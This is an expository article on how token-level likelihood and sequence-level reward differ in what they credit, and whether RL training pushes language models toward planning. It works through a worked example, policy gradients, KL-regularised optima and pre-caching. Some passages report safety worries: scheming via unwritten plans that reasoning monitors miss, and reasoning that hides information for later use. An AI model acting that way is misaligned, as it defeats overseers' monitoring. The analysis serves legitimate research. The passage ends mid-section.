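# Token-level likelihood, sequence-level reward and the incentive to look ahead in language models

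## How the two objectives score a text

A language model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Most current models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate one token at a time and base each prediction on the tokens before it. Developers usually train them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token of a very large body of existing text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, including further training on written examples (supervised fine-tuning) and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

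A common argument is that next-token prediction rewards nothing beyond the next token, whereas a score on a finished answer rewards any computation that anticipates later steps, and so pushes the model towards planning. People have drawn large conclusions about AI safety from this argument. Testing it requires some care about what each objective scores.

### Text that already exists

The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the usual pretraining objective as a loss to minimise. With the sign turned round, it is a quantity to maximise:

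$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]
$$

In this objective, the token-level likelihood, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each position contributes one number, which is zero if the model gave the true token a probability of 1 and more negative the lower that probability was.

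During training, the model receives the true text up to position $t$ as its input, even where it guessed an earlier token wrong. This is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trace it to a 1989 paper by Ronald Williams and David Zipser and warn against confusing it with autoregressive generation, where the model's own output becomes its next input. A model may predict well from true text but make mistakes when it continues from its own output (a mismatch called exposure bias), or it may never learn to predict well in the first place. Teacher forcing also makes training consequence-blind, meaning that the model's prediction at one position doesn't change the text at the next, which always comes from the data.

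Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same formula and changes the data to example questions and answers. Lambert describes it as a per-token update, in contrast to methods that tune the response as a whole.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded the next token. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that comes later. Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that the training data continue the sentence with "an accountant" in 60% of cases, "a bookkeeper" in 30% and "an auditor" in 10%, and that each word is one token. A model whose probabilities match those shares gives "an" a probability of 0.7 and "a" 0.3. After "an", it gives "accountant" a probability of six sevenths and "auditor" one seventh. After "a", it gives "bookkeeper" a probability of 1. In natural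 logarithms, rounded, the three continuations score as follows.

| Continuation | Share of the data | Score of the article | Score of the noun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an accountant | 60% | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.51 |
| a bookkeeper | 30% | −1.20 | 0 | −1.20 |
| an auditor | 10% | −0.36 | −1.95 | −2.30 |

Each total is the logarithm of the continuation's share, as the chain rule requires. In the article column, "an" scores −0.36 whether "accountant" or "auditor" follows. When people call next-token training local, they mean that a token's score doesn't depend on the tokens that follow it.

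### Text that the model writes

In reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt $x$ and generates a complete text $y$, called a rollout, conditioning each token on the prompt and its own earlier tokens. An outcome reward, $R(x,y)$, is a single score for the whole rollout. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check, such as whether the final answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Training on such scores of whole sequences is called sequence-level training.

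The field calls the model a policy, $\pi_\theta$. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, gives the objective in its compact form, the expected reward:

$$
J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]
$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is now a collection of prompts. The parameters $\theta$ have moved. In the likelihood they set the score of a fixed text, and here they determine which texts come up for scoring at all.

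That raises a practical difficulty, because the reward may be a bare "correct" or "incorrect" from a checker, through which no one can differentiate. The way round it takes two lines. For a fixed prompt, the expected reward is a sum over all possible rollouts of their probability times their reward. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$
\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).
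$$

The right-hand side is again an average over rollouts, which a computer can estimate by generating some. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and this gives the basic policy gradient:

$$
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right]
$$

Each term in the sum is a direction in which to move the parameters to make one token more likely after the tokens before it, and the reward sets how far to move. Ronald Williams named this estimator REINFORCE. The derivation holds for any reward that does not itself depend on $\theta$, even one that measures nothing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), for example, applies the procedure with rewards that carry no information about whether a response is correct.

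The formula multiplies a sum over tokens by the reward. If the reward is always 1 and the texts come from the data instead of the model, the formula gives the gradient of the token-level likelihood.

Practical systems usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of other rollouts for the same prompt, from each rollout's reward. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Rollouts that do worse than the baseline then become less likely. Many systems also apply a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution moves away from that of a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often turn this penalty off.

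In the simplest form of the method, every token of a rollout receives the same credit, because the reward multiplies the whole sum. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that the filler phrase "Let me think" then gets the same weight as the calculation "23+45=68". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained about this in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. If a model tries a maths problem a hundred times and three attempts reach the right answer, he said, "every single token gets upweighted" in those three, including the wrong turns. Much of this misplaced credit should cancel over enough rollouts, since useless filler appears in failures about as often as in successes. But that takes a lot of rollouts, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the question of which tokens earned the reward as still open.

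Some methods spread the credit unevenly. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind much early RLHF, trains an extra network to estimate the value of each partial text, so tokens in one rollout can receive different credit. Khandoga and colleagues mask stretches of the model's reasoning, measure how much the probability of the answer falls, and give more weight to the stretches that cause a larger fall.

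If a grader gives 1 to "a bookkeeper" and 0 to everything else, three in ten rollouts from the model in the table earn the reward, so the average reward is 0.3. With equal credit and that average as the baseline, a rollout of "a bookkeeper" raises the probability of both its words with a weight of 0.7, while a rollout of "an accountant" lowers the probability of both its words with a weight of 0.3. The article "a" therefore gains credit for the noun that came after it.

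### The argument from objectives to planning

With both objectives on the table, the argument can take the form of four steps.

1. Likelihood training scores each token separately, on how well the model predicted it from the text before.
2. Outcome reward scores a whole trajectory, the full run of tokens from first to last, and credits the tokens with the result.
3. So only outcome reward gives credit to computation at an early token that pays off at later ones.
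4. Training strengthens the capabilities that its objective rewards, so outcome training selects for planning and likelihood training does not.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a 2024 forum post, argues that laboratories should stay with what it calls pure language modelling. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence and "RL" is reinforcement learning.) OpenAI had recently introduced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The writer argues that pure language models have no reason to lie strategically "because they are not trained to plan ahead", whereas models with reinforcement learning at the core of their training are "explicitly trained to plan ahead" and rewarded for strategic behaviour.

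When a reader asked why reinforcement learning should have this effect, the writer gave an answer that closely matches the first two steps of the argument. The writer said that a language model predicts the most likely next token, T1, and then the most likely T2 given T1. Under reinforcement learning, the model optimises the whole sequence from T1 to Tn, and rewards for everything up to Tn count towards the choice of T1.

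*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, a 2023 post by the same writer, makes the fourth step explicit. It argues that a capability arises only if the training objective rewards it, and then compares two models. Models A and B both give satisfactory answers, but B can also write exactly the text that will let its future self carry out a plan no human would understand. According to the post, nothing in the language-modelling objective favours B over A.

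One commenter on the 2024 post asked why the worry did not extend to RLHF, which the writer was willing to accept. The question is fair, because RLHF also scores the response as a whole and the four steps apply to it too. The writer replied that planning helps with complex problems but helps much less with producing text that a user will like. The writer's claim is therefore narrower than the four steps, because it also assumes that some tasks need more planning than others. The writer's worry is about "open-ended RL", meaning training that makes models more capable by rewarding them for solving hard problems.

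People concerned with AI safety care about these incentives partly because they hope to supervise models by having a person or another program read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting such a monitor. The 2024 post describes a related risk that, if only the final result earns reward, a model may learn to write plausible reasoning that carries hidden information for its own later use.

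The commenter who had asked about RLHF agreed that reinforcement learning makes models more agentic, but still favoured it. The commenter imagined a large model that learns modular arithmetic from bare questions and answers, and a small one that learns it only when developers reward it for reasoning its way to correct answers. Both end up equally good at the task, but the large model computes its answers internally, where nobody can follow the steps, while the small one has to reason in words.

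The balance of training has also been shifting toward post-training. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Post-training has since taken up much more computing power. If the argument is right, the part of training that selects for planning is growing.

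### Lookahead, latent planning and goals

"Planning ahead" can refer to several abilities, and a model might have one without the others. The least demanding is lookahead, which is computation at one position that depends on what may come at later positions. A model is looking ahead if it gives "an" a probability of 0.7 by working out which nouns could follow, but not if it has memorised how often "an" follows this sentence, even though the output would be identical.

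Latent planning takes place in the model's hidden activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for it. The model must have a representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the text before the word so that the word fits. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may meet only the first condition. A representation of Austin may already be active at "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" anyway, so the representation probably hasn't shaped the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen also reject a weaker test that earlier researchers used, which was whether a future token can be read from the activations, because a model that only ever prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass it.

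Goal-directedness means choosing tokens for the effect they will have. The 2023 post defines agency similarly. Under its definition, a question-answering system is an agent if it forms a plan for producing a good answer and then executes it. A system that can simulate people and describe plans in detail is not an agent unless it plans to do something itself.

The accountant sentence shows how close these abilities are. A model may represent "accountant" early and print "an" because of it, which satisfies both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, while only predicting how such sentences usually continue. A goal-directed model scored by the bookkeeper grader would print "a" because "a" can be followed by "bookkeeper", which earns the reward. Both models compute something about a noun they have not yet written, but only the goal-directed one picks its article to produce a particular noun.

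## What the best possible model does under each objective

The four-step argument is about what each objective rewards, so one way to test it is to work out which model would score highest under each objective. Whether training finds that model is a separate and harder question.

### The best next-token predictor

Suppose that after a given sequence of words, the next token in the data is "an" 70% of the time and "a" 30% of the time. If the model gives "an" a probability of $p$ and "a" the remaining $1-p$, its average log-likelihood at that position is $0.7\log p + 0.3\log(1-p)$. This is highest when $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.7$. The same calculation works for any number of tokens. The best next-token predictor therefore gives each token the probability with which it follows the preceding words in the source of the data.

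That probability is a sum over continuations. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a textbook, defines the prefix probability of a string as the total probability of all texts that begin with it. By the chain rule, the probability of a next token $v$ after a partial text $s$ is one prefix probability divided by another:

$$
P(v \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{z} P(s\,v\,z)}{\sum_{v'}\sum_{z} P(s\,v'\,z)}
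$$

Here $z$ runs over every possible continuation of the text, and $v'$ over every possible next token. In the accountant sentence, the 0.7 for "an" is the combined share of "accountant" and "auditor", and the 0.3 for "a" is the share of "bookkeeper".

A model can memorise the 0.7 only if this exact sentence appears often enough in the training data, and most sentences are new. A model given "Someone who examines eyes is" for the first time has no stored frequency to use, so it has to look ahead by inferring the likely nouns from the description, and then the first sounds of those nouns.

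A model that fails to anticipate the noun scores worse on the article before it. Suppose a model ignores the occupation and gives "a" a probability of, say, 0.85 everywhere, because "a" is much more common than "an" in English. Its average score on the article in the accountant sentence is −1.38, compared with −0.61 for the best predictor.

Even if only outcome reward credits an early computation for its later benefits, working out the noun in advance also immediately improves the model's score on the article before it. So the argument doesn't show that likelihood training fails to select for planning, if "planning" means lookahead.

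Generating one token at a time also doesn't limit which distributions a model can have in principle. The textbook proves that every language model, including one defined by scoring whole texts, has an equivalent that works token by token. The equivalent's next-token probabilities are the ratios of prefix probabilities above.

### The best policy under a reward

With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward minus a cost for departing from the reference model:

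$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]
$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

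Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best policy is. Start with the answer, which multiplies each text's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$ and then rescales so that everything sums to 1:

$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}
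$$

Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta\left(\log \pi^* - \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \log Z\right)$. Putting this into the objective makes the reference terms cancel and leaves

$$
\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right).
$$

Because $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is highest when the remaining KL divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory by Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov in the 2000s. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that it holds for both RLHF and verifiable rewards.

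When the grader rewards only "a bookkeeper" and $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential factor is $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$ for "a bookkeeper" and 1 for the rest.

| Continuation | Reference probability | Factor | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an accountant | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| a bookkeeper | 0.30 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.76 |
| an auditor | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 2.92, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of "a" has risen from 0.30 to 0.76. The policy in the table scores about 0.54 on the objective, which is higher than either extreme. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.30, and always writing "a bookkeeper" scores only about 0.40 because the penalty cancels much of its full reward of 1.

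The noun probabilities have not moved at all. After "a", "bookkeeper" had a probability of 1 before and still does, and after "an", "accountant" still beats "auditor" by six to one. The reward is for a noun, yet the whole change is in the article. Token by token, the best policy is

$$
\pi^*(v \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R/\beta} \mid s, v\right],
$$

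where the expectation runs over the texts that the reference model would write after adding $v$. To choose its article, the policy needs a forecast of what could follow each one and how well it would do.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, and the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence. In the example, the prior odds on "a bookkeeper" are 3 to 7, and the evidence multiplies them by 7.39, giving odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.76. On this reading, the best policy under a reward is still a kind of predictor, which predicts how the text would continue given that it scores well.

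Suppose someone generates 1,000 sentences from the reference model, gets 600 with "accountant", 300 with "bookkeeper" and 100 with "auditor", and counts each bookkeeper sentence 7.39 times. The bookkeeper sentences now make up 76% of the total weight. Ordinary next-token training on this weighted collection, with teacher forcing, has the same optimum as the reinforcement learning. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* draws the same link between this kind of reinforcement learning and reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning. The equivalence applies only to the optimum. If the reference model writes a good answer once in a billion attempts, it is impractical to collect enough good answers to train on, whereas reinforcement learning may reach them gradually. Still, an objective that scores each token separately can have the same best model as one that scores the whole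 text. The two optima in the accountant example differ because the objectives give different weights to the possible futures.

As $\beta$ shrinks, the penalty matters less. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes "a" with a probability of about 0.9999, and with no penalty the probability is 1. But when several answers earn the full reward, a tiny penalty and no penalty have very different effects. Suppose the grader accepts both "an accountant" and "a bookkeeper". With a vanishingly small $\beta$, the best policy drops "auditor" and keeps the other two in their old proportion of two to one, so "a" has a probability of one third. Dymetman calls this the filtered model, because it is the reference model with every failure removed. With $\beta = 0$, any mixture of the two answers earns 1, so a best policy can give "a" any probability from 0 to 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse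 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward alone concentrates a policy on a few outcomes and that a KL penalty only counteracts this tendency.

One of these equally good policies always writes "an accountant", which a model could do for this prompt by memorising two words. Outcome reward can therefore require less lookahead than likelihood, which is maximised only when the model gives every noun the right probability. The reduction is smaller for a model that faces many different prompts, because it still has to find an answer that the grader will accept for each one.

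### Two ways of writing the same model

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025; revised and presented at ICML in 2026) explains in detail how a score on whole texts turns into next-token probabilities. An energy-based model gives a single score, $F(x,y)$, to a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and makes the response's probability proportional to $e^{F(x,y)}$. The best policy under a KL penalty is a model of this kind, and its score is the reward divided by $\beta$, plus the response's log-probability under the reference model.

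Their construction begins by splitting the whole score into parts $r(s,v)$, one for each token $v$ added to a partial text $s$. The split can be as lopsided as one likes. Every token may get zero except the last, which then gets the entire score. An autoregressive model, for its part, computes a number called a logit, $q(s,v)$, for each candidate next token, and turns the logits into probabilities. The two match when

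$$
q(s,v) = r(s,v) + V(sv), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{v} e^{q(s,v)},
$$

with $q = r$ for the token that ends the text. The probability of $v$ after $s$ is then $e^{q(s,v) - V(s)}$. $V$ is the soft value function. Working backwards from the ends of all possible texts, $V(s)$ comes out as the logarithm of the summed exponentiated scores of everything that could follow $s$. It is "soft" because every continuation adds something to it, where an ordinary value function would take only the best.

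For the accountant sentence, we assign the whole score to the noun and include the reward for "bookkeeper" at $\beta = 0.5$. "Accountant" scores −0.51 and "auditor" scores −2.30, which are their logarithms from the first table. "Bookkeeper" scores −1.20 plus a bonus of 2, or 0.80.

1. The value of having written "an" is $\log(0.6 + 0.1)$, about −0.36. The value of having written "a" is 0.80.
2. The articles have no score of their own in this split, so these values are their logits.
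3. The value before the article is $\log(0.70 + 2.22)$, about 1.07.
4. The probability of "a" is $e^{0.80 - 1.07}$, or about 0.76.

Without the reward, the value of "a" is −1.20, the value before the article is 0, and the probability of "a" is $e^{-1.20}$, or 0.30. The same recursion gives both optima, and in each the logit of the article equals the value of what could come after it.

This recursion is the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, where it applies to agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Because every token makes a text longer, the text never returns to an earlier state, and one backward pass gives the exact values. When an agent can return to an earlier state, finding the values takes repeated approximation.

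The recursion can also be reversed by subtracting $V(sv)$ from each logit of an autoregressive model, which gives the scores of an equivalent energy-based model. Blondel and colleagues call this correspondence a bijection because, once the scores are split by token, each model of one kind has exactly one partner of the other. Converting logits to scores takes little computation, proportional to the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary. Converting scores to logits by brute force is infeasible for real text because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of twenty tokens.

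The bijection alone shows less than the paper's title might suggest, because it holds for every autoregressive model. Even a bad model that writes "a" before every noun has an energy-based counterpart, though it doesn't look ahead at all. The relevant question for planning is which model fits the data best, and the paper has a further result on that.

Fitting an energy-based model by likelihood compares the true response with every possible response, through the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting an autoregressive model by teacher forcing requires only the sums over next tokens along the true text. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model nevertheless have the same lowest possible loss on any data distribution, and that the recursion turns a best model of one kind into a best model of the other. The proof assigns any whole-text score to the final token,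 then uses the bijection to convert it into logits that give the same probabilities. A perfectly trained next-token predictor therefore gives whole texts the same probabilities as a perfectly trained model that scores them whole, even though it only continued true text during training.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* describes teacher forcing as optimal "in function space", where $q$ can be any function at all, like a table with a separate, freely set entry for every pairing of partial text and next token. The paper's plain-language summary on the conference's website says that a perfect next-word predictor is "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The "as if" matters because the predictor's probabilities take every possible continuation into account, but it doesn't choose words to reach a particular one. In the accountant sentence,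 it would write "bookkeeper" 30% of the time because that is how often the word appears there in the data.

Real networks only approximate the ideal logits, and the paper also bounds the effect of these errors. If no logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$ and no text has more than $T$ tokens, the KL divergence between the autoregressive model and the energy-based one is at most $2T\varepsilon$. With errors of up to 0.01, the bound is a negligible 0.04 for two-word continuations. For a response of 1,000 tokens it is 20, which would allow a typical text to be hundreds of millions of times more likely under one model than under the other. This is a worst case, and real errors may well partly cancel, but the guarantee is weak at the lengths where planning would be most useful. The paper adds that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small,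 but the existing proof needs a network whose internal width grows with the vocabulary.

To check the theory, Blondel and colleagues trained transformers on two artificial languages small enough for a computer to list every text. One had eight tokens and texts of length four (4,096 texts), and the other had four tokens and texts of length eight (65,536 texts). They compared autoregressive models, which used only earlier tokens, with energy-based models, which processed the whole text at once and gave it a single score. Both kinds reached the same lowest loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. After conversion through the recursion, their logits also agreed, except where one text had nearly all the probability. In that case only the probabilities matched, because many different logits give nearly the same probabilities.

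These experiments show that a network given only the preceding text can learn to take tens of thousands of possible continuations into account. They don't show that it would generalise, because the researchers computed the loss exactly over all the texts in the language, which left no unseen texts to test the models on.

### What can keep a model from its optimum

Both optima depend on what may come later in the sequence. The likelihood optimum weights each possible continuation by its share of the data, while the reward optimum weights it by its probability under the reference model times the exponentiated reward. The theory doesn't establish whether training reaches either optimum.

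Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence ignores optimisation error, where training stops short of the best model, and approximation error, where the network cannot represent it. They also point out that an autoregressive network must model both the score of the present token and, using only the text so far, a value function that sums over all possible futures, whereas an energy-based network only has to score the finished text. They leave for later work how much harder the autoregressive network's task is to learn, but they attribute a known failure of next-token training on a small path-finding task to the difficulty of minimising the objective, not to the objective itself. They also cite a result that imitation learning need not take more examples as sequences get longer.

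Some value functions are too hard for any autoregressive model of reasonable size to compute. Standard models do a limited amount of computation for each token, which grows only polynomially with the length of the text. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that such models cannot match distributions whose next-token probabilities take more computation than that, however much data developers train them on. A forum post, *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*, gives an example based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, using texts that state the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. A program that can work in any order can easily write such a text by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to write the product first and then factor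 it. If the text gave the primes first, the same model would only have to multiply. Letting a model write out its working before its answer can help for a similar reason. Blondel and colleagues note that their theory doesn't yet cover such "thinking traces".

Reward can make the problem harder than the original prediction task. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that computing each next-token probability may be easy while conditioning on a property of the complete text remains hard. For example, a reference model might write attempts at a difficult puzzle the way ordinary people do, mistakes included. To predict the first move, it only needs to know how people tend to begin. If correct solutions are rewarded and $\beta$ is small, the best policy's first move depends on which openings can still lead to a solution. At most, then, the theory supports the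 original argument to this extent, that on some tasks outcome reward requires much more lookahead than predicting ordinary text. Predicting text by people who reliably solve such puzzles would require about as much.

An objective that rewards lookahead doesn't guarantee that training will produce it, either. Dymetman trained a very small model on sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, with a reward whenever the first symbol matched the last. Nine of the 27 sequences earn it. The model chose its last symbol based only on the middle one, so it had no access to the first. At $\beta = 0.2$, 97% of its output consisted of 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous symbol. At $\beta = 0.1$, 97% was 000 alone. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six rewarded sequences whose middle symbol differs from the other two. The trained model earned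 almost the full reward without any link between the first symbol and the last. Its limited memory was partly responsible, but training with a small $\beta$ still collapsed when Dymetman gave the model access to both earlier symbols, which made it capable of matching the filtered model.

Likelihood training also falls short of its optimum. Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice between "a" and "an" on Qwen-3 models, which are open models from Alibaba. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Of the five models they studied most closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. These models had also been post-trained, so the results don't isolate the effect of likelihood training. A similar test with "is" and "are" suggests that the smaller models failed to use the upcoming word when choosing an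 earlier one. When asked how many dogs remained after some had left, they could work out that the answer was one but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

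## Two ways a later token can influence an earlier one

The third step of the argument is that only outcome reward gives computation at an early token credit for its benefit at later ones. Training assigns credit through gradients, so one can check this claim by tracing gradients back from a later token. One route passes through the model's hidden states, and the other through the token that the model writes. Likelihood training has only the first.

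### Credit through hidden states

At each position in a text, a transformer computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, at each layer. Its attention mechanism lets each layer use the hidden states of earlier positions but not later ones. The prediction at position $j$ therefore depends on the computation at every earlier position.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, work out what this means for training. They begin by pretending that the network has a separate copy of its parameters at each position, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, which in next-token training is minus the log-probability of the true token that follows. This loss depends on the copies from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_j$ and on none of the later ones. A real transformer uses the same parameters everywhere, so its gradient is the sum of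 the gradients for all the copies:

$$
\nabla_\theta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j
$$

The first sum adjusts the computation at each position to improve that position's own prediction, and the double sum adjusts it to improve later predictions. The double sum's terms are called off-diagonal because they lie off the diagonal of a grid with a row for each $i$ and a column for each $j$. A text with 1,000 positions has 1,000 diagonal terms and 499,500 off-diagonal ones, though many of these may be tiny.

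For two neighbouring positions, an off-diagonal term is a product of two effects:

$$
\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_{i+1} = \frac{\partial \ell_{i+1}}{\partial h_i}\, \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \theta_i}
$$

where $h_i$ stands for the hidden states at position $i$. The parameters change the hidden states, and the hidden states change the later loss. Between distant positions, the influence can also pass through the hidden states in between, and the gradient adds up all these paths.

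In the accountant sentence, the model predicts the article at "is" and the noun at the article. The off-diagonal term measures how changing the computation at "is" would change the loss on the noun. If working out the occupation at "is" helps the model predict the noun at the next position, the update strengthens that computation.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons a hidden state might be useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes features because they will help later predictions, although they don't help the present one. Breadcrumbs are features computed for the present prediction that happen to help later ones too. Working out the occupation at "is" helps predict both the article and the noun, so it could be a breadcrumb. Working out the person's likely salary there, in case a later sentence mentions it, would be pre-caching. Off-diagonal terms are the part of the gradient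 that encourages pre-caching, but a model could leave breadcrumbs without them.

The policy gradient has off-diagonal terms as well. Splitting the parameters into copies in the same way gives

$$
\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \sum_{j} \sum_{i \le j} \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\right]
$$

where $i$ runs over the position that predicts $y_j$ and every position before it, including those in the prompt. The reward multiplies these terms, but they pass through the same hidden states. The third step of the argument is therefore wrong about computation, because both objectives credit early computation for its use in later predictions. How much pre-caching results is a separate matter, and Wu and colleagues found little of it in small language models and more in larger ones.

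### Credit through the emitted token

In a rollout, each token the model writes becomes part of the model's input. That token changes what the model writes next, so it can change the reward.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives a general recipe for finding gradients when a program makes random choices along the way. The recipe is to differentiate

$$
L(\theta) = \sum_{w} \log p_\theta(w \mid \text{deps}_w)\, \hat{Q}_w + \sum_{c} c(\text{deps}_c)
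$$

Here $w$ ranges over the program's random choices and $c$ over its costs, and "deps" means what a choice or cost depends on. $\hat{Q}_w$ is the sum of the costs that $w$ influences. As *DiCE* (2018) explains, it is a fixed number computed from the sample, so no gradient flows through it.

Under teacher forcing, the text comes from the data and the model makes no random choices, so the first sum is empty. The second sum contains the token losses, and differentiating them gives the diagonal and off-diagonal terms above. In a rollout, the model samples every token, and the only loss is the negative reward. An outcome reward depends on the tokens but not directly on the parameters, so the second sum contributes nothing to the gradient. The first sum gives the policy gradient with its sign reversed. The credit that passes through an emitted token is the weight on its log-probability, which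 depends on what came after the token.

Suppose the model in the accountant example raises the probability of "a" from 0.3 to 0.5. This might seem worthwhile, because "a" leaves only one possible noun, while "an" leaves two. The table gives average losses in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| | "a" at 0.3 | "a" at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the article in the data | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| Loss on the noun in the data | 0.287 | 0.287 |
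| Loss on the noun if it followed the model's own article | 0.287 | 0.205 |

Likelihood training uses the losses in the first two rows. The loss on the article rises by 0.082, and the loss on the noun stays the same because "an" still comes before 70% of the nouns in the data, so the shift only makes the total worse. In the last row, the model writes the article, and a noun follows in the same proportions as it does after that article in the data. The shift then makes the noun easier to predict, and always writing "a" would reduce the noun's loss to zero. Training on that loss, with credit for the choice of article, would reward the model for choosing the article that makes the noun easier to predict.

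The gradients also differ. Raising the logit of "a" by 0.01 raises its probability by about 0.0021. If a grader rewards only "a bookkeeper", the expected reward rises by the same amount. Under teacher forcing, the loss on the noun doesn't change. A real update changes parameters that both predictions share, so it may alter the hidden states used to predict the noun, but the article's probability itself doesn't affect the noun's loss.

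To look for this kind of steering in a trained model, a forum user proposed inserting long runs of a made-up word at random places in the training text, then checking whether the model predicts the word more often than it occurs. A model would over-predict the word if it accepted a small loss now in exchange for easy predictions later. The proposer doubted that GPT-3 would do this. The training text is fixed, so the model's predictions can't cause a run of the word to begin.

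The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about choosing tokens. Outcome reward credits a token for its consequences, which teacher forcing on a fixed text never does.

### Three kinds of myopia

AI safety researchers discuss these incentives under the name "myopia". In the forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) distinguishes three meanings of the word.

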